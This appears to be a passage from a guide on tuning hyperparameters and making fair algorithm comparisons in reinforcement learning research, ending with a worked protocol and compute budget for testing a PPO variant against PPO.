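- **Measuring ideal performance.** This shows how well an algorithm can do with nearly the best settings. It suits new algorithms with hyperparameters that nobody has studied much, especially if a later version could set them automatically. Each algorithm gets the same number of configurations, and fresh runs or resampling account for lucky winners.
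- **Predicting performance in deployment.** An algorithm that controls the cooling of a data centre can't try even a handful of configurations on the real system. It has to come with its hyperparameters fixed, or with a procedure for setting them.

Patterson and colleagues regard tuning for deployment as an open problem. One option is to tune on a few related environments, but nobody knows how to choose them well. Another is to learn a simulator from the real system's data and tune inside it, but this works only as well as the simulator does. Library defaults are reasonable for choosing between two code bases, because the comparison is then between the packages as shipped.

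### Should researchers tune everything and rank the results?

Eimer and colleagues want researchers to tune every method automatically over a broad search space. Different hyperparameters mattered in different environments in their sweeps, so they see little reason to tune only a subset when there are up to about 14, unless researchers already know which ones matter. They also consider a comparison fair only if its baselines are competently tuned.

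Patterson and colleagues are more sceptical of what such a search achieves. They write that sweeps "are not a general-purpose method for finding hyperparameters" and belong in experiments aimed at understanding algorithms. They generally advise against reporting the best score for each environment, because a sweep can make an algorithm look better than it is and a user with a new task may be unable to run one.

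They also doubt that ranking algorithms is a useful goal, and title their section on it "Ranking algorithms (maybe don't)". A few benchmarks are a small, biased sample of the problems people might use an algorithm for. Explanations of why an algorithm fails tend to apply to new problems better than rankings do. For example, some value-learning methods often become unstable when they learn from their own estimates, use data from a different policy, and approximate values with a function such as a neural network, all at once. Someone with a new task can check for these three conditions, but would get little guidance from an algorithm's rank on Atari.

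PufferLib's developers rely on search even more than Eimer and colleagues do. PufferAI describes the library's basic unit of compute as "a hyperparameter sweep, not a single experiment". The library's tuner, Protein, weighs score against training time, so a sweep produces good configurations for a range of training times. Sweeping by default is practical only when runs are short.

*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) argues that an algorithm's performance often depends more on its hyperparameters than on its mathematical properties. One of its examples is DQN, which improved significantly when researchers replaced its original optimiser with Adam. This is a reason to tune every method before comparing them, and to avoid treating a benchmark ranking as a measure of the underlying ideas.

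#### A baseline that caught up

A case study by Patterson and colleagues supports the demand for well-tuned baselines. They repeated a HalfCheetah experiment from the 2018 paper that introduced SAC. The experiment used DDPG as a baseline, and they ran each algorithm 30 times instead of the original five.

With the settings from the paper, SAC's average return was lower than the published one. The released code contained an option, not mentioned in the paper, that makes the agent take random actions for the first 10,000 steps. With this option, the average closely matched the paper's. The spread between runs was still wider than in the original, and came close to the published spread only when Patterson and colleagues kept the best five of the 30 seeds. They call this bad practice and did it only to see whether it could reproduce the published curves. The match does not prove that the original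 team selected seeds, because five runs can also show a small spread by chance.

They then gave DDPG tuned settings from another code base and a different kind of exploration noise. Without the random first steps, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better. The random start helped both algorithms considerably.

The two sides therefore disagree more about what a result means than about procedure. A claim that one algorithm outperforms another needs tuned baselines and fresh seeds, and holds for the tested environments and budget. For a claim that a change fixes a particular problem, a dense sweep of the baseline on a task with that problem is better evidence than a broad search on a benchmark. One good configuration is enough to show that the new method works.

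### What automatic tuning fixes, and what it leaves open

Feurer and Hutter consider automatic tuning clearly more reproducible than manual search. It can produce a complete list of trials, it has a budget that readers can count, and another team can rerun it, but none of this guarantees a fair comparison.

One remaining problem is that a person still chooses the search space. An author who knows that a new method works best with a learning rate near 0.001 may centre the range there, even if the baseline does better at 0.0001. It is safer to centre the space on the baseline's best known configuration, as Kleuker and colleagues did with SAC.

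Researchers can also check whether a range was too narrow. If good configurations are concentrated near the edges, the best values may lie outside. Omi and colleagues counted the trials with at least one hyperparameter within 5% of the edge of its range, and compared their share of all trials with their share of the best 10%. The share rose most for CQL, from 78.5% to 83.3%. The median change across algorithms was 0.1 percentage points, so the ranges were probably wide enough for most of them. High shares are normal because a configuration with many hyperparameters is likely to have at least one near an edge.

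The tuner adds its own randomness. On Pendulum with three hyperparameters, random search reached an average cost of 401 over five searches, with a standard deviation of 363. Some searches found a good configuration and others failed. A paper based on a single search could report either result, so researchers should record the tuner's seed and repeat the search if compute allows.

Even an exact rerun of a configuration may give different returns, and Kleuker and colleagues list hardware nondeterminism among the reasons. A second team should therefore expect to reproduce the distribution of scores rather than each score, and papers should report enough runs to show that distribution.

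Automatic tuning also favours those with more compute. In *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, each of the 30 trials trained 20 seeds, for up to 600 training runs per method and task. The final evaluation took another 100 runs, except on one task, where graphics card memory limited it to 50. Patterson and colleagues say a lack of compute does not excuse an inadequate experiment, and advise researchers to choose a smaller question they can answer with the compute they have.

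### When hand tuning is good enough

Hand tuning can support a credible comparison if the researcher keeps a full record. The record should include every run, even those stopped early, with its configuration, seed, length and score, and a short note on why the researcher chose the next configuration. Others can't repeat the researcher's judgement exactly, but they can count the runs and see which values the researcher didn't try.

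The paper should also state how much tuning each method received. A researcher could set a limit of 40 runs per method before starting, and use all 40 on the baseline even if the new method is already ahead. The log of runs should include those made during development.

Patterson and colleagues suggest two ways to offset the author's advantage. One is to test on environments where the baseline's designers reported good results, using the designers' configurations for those environments, because the designers had every reason to tune the baseline well. The other is to deliberately handicap the new method, for example with a smaller network. If it still wins, its true lead is probably at least as large as the measured one.

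Finally, researchers should test the chosen configurations on seeds not used for tuning, and fix the number of test seeds in advance. Under these conditions, hand tuning gives usable evidence about the configurations it found. It is still weak evidence that an algorithm cannot do better, because another person might have tried other settings.

### A worked protocol: a PPO variant against PPO

Suppose a researcher changes how PPO scales its advantages, which adds two hyperparameters, and wants to know whether the variant beats plain PPO on five simulated robots. Each run lasts 3 million timesteps.

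1. **Write down the claim.** Before any run, fix the environments, the score and the main result, for example the average final return across the five robots with one configuration per method. A run that diverges gets the score of a random policy and stays in the average.
2. **Run the published PPO configuration** with 30 test seeds on each robot. These runs set the scale, where a random policy scores 0 and published PPO scores 1. They also show how much scores vary between seeds.
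3. **Draw the search space** around the published PPO values. Both methods get the same ranges for eight shared hyperparameters, including γ and λ, and the variant gets two more.
4. **Sample 50 configurations** with one recorded seed. Each PPO configuration has a partner for the variant with the same eight shared values and random values for the other two. Train all of them with three tuning seeds on every robot.
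5. **Check the edges.** If the best configurations of either method cluster at the end of a range, widen the range for both and draw 20 more configurations for each.
6. **Select and retrain.** Choose each method's best single configuration for all five robots, and its best configuration for each robot. Train both choices with 30 test seeds per robot. Give both methods the same environment seeds, and set the agent's seeds separately.
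7. **Publish everything**, including all trial scores, the code, the package versions, the hardware and the number of runs made while developing the variant.

| Stage | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Published PPO | 30 seeds × 5 robots | 150 |
| Random search | 2 methods × 50 configurations × 3 seeds × 5 robots | 1,500 |
| Test with one configuration for all robots | 2 methods × 30 seeds × 5 robots | 300 |
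| Test with one configuration per robot | 2 methods × 30 seeds × 5 robots | 300 |
| Total | | 2,250 |
| Reserve for a wider range | 2 methods × 20 configurations × 3 seeds × 5 robots | 600 |

The 2,250 runs take 6.75 billion timesteps. Adkins and colleagues reached about 92,000 timesteps per second on one graphics card, and at that speed the runs would take roughly 20 hours. At 1,000 timesteps per second, they would take 78 days.

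The number of test seeds depends on the smallest difference Δ worth detecting and on the standard deviation σ between runs of the same configuration. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each method needs about

$$n \approx 15.7 \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives 16 seeds per method to detect a gain of five percentage points, 44 for three points and 99 for two. These figures correspond to a standard deviation of about five points. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of seeds needed.

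If σ is 0.1 on the normalised scale, a researcher with 30 seeds can detect a difference of about 0.07 on a single robot and 0.03 in the average over five. If step 2 gives a σ of 0.2, the researcher needs four times as many seeds for the same precision, or can detect only differences at least twice as large. Using the same environment seeds for both methods can reduce the number needed, because the researcher can analyse the difference within each pair of runs, which cancels some of the randomness they share. Patterson and colleagues warn that even 30 runs can be too few when scores are heavily skewed, as PPO's may be.

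The two tests may disagree. If the variant wins only with a separate configuration for each robot, the paper should recommend it to people who can tune for each task and say that plain PPO is as good or better without such tuning. The 50 matched pairs also show, without any selection, how often the variant helps at the same shared settings. If the interval around the average difference includes zero, the paper can report no clear difference and give the interval so that readers can see how large a gain it could have missed.

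A group with a slow simulator can use a smaller version. With three robots, 25 configurations per method and one tuning seed, the search takes 150 runs. Testing one configuration per method on 30 fresh seeds per robot takes another 180. At a million timesteps per run and 1,000 timesteps per second, the 330 runs take just under four days. This version doesn't tune separately for each robot or leave spare runs for widening the ranges, so its results support only claims about one configuration per method on those three robots after 25 trials.
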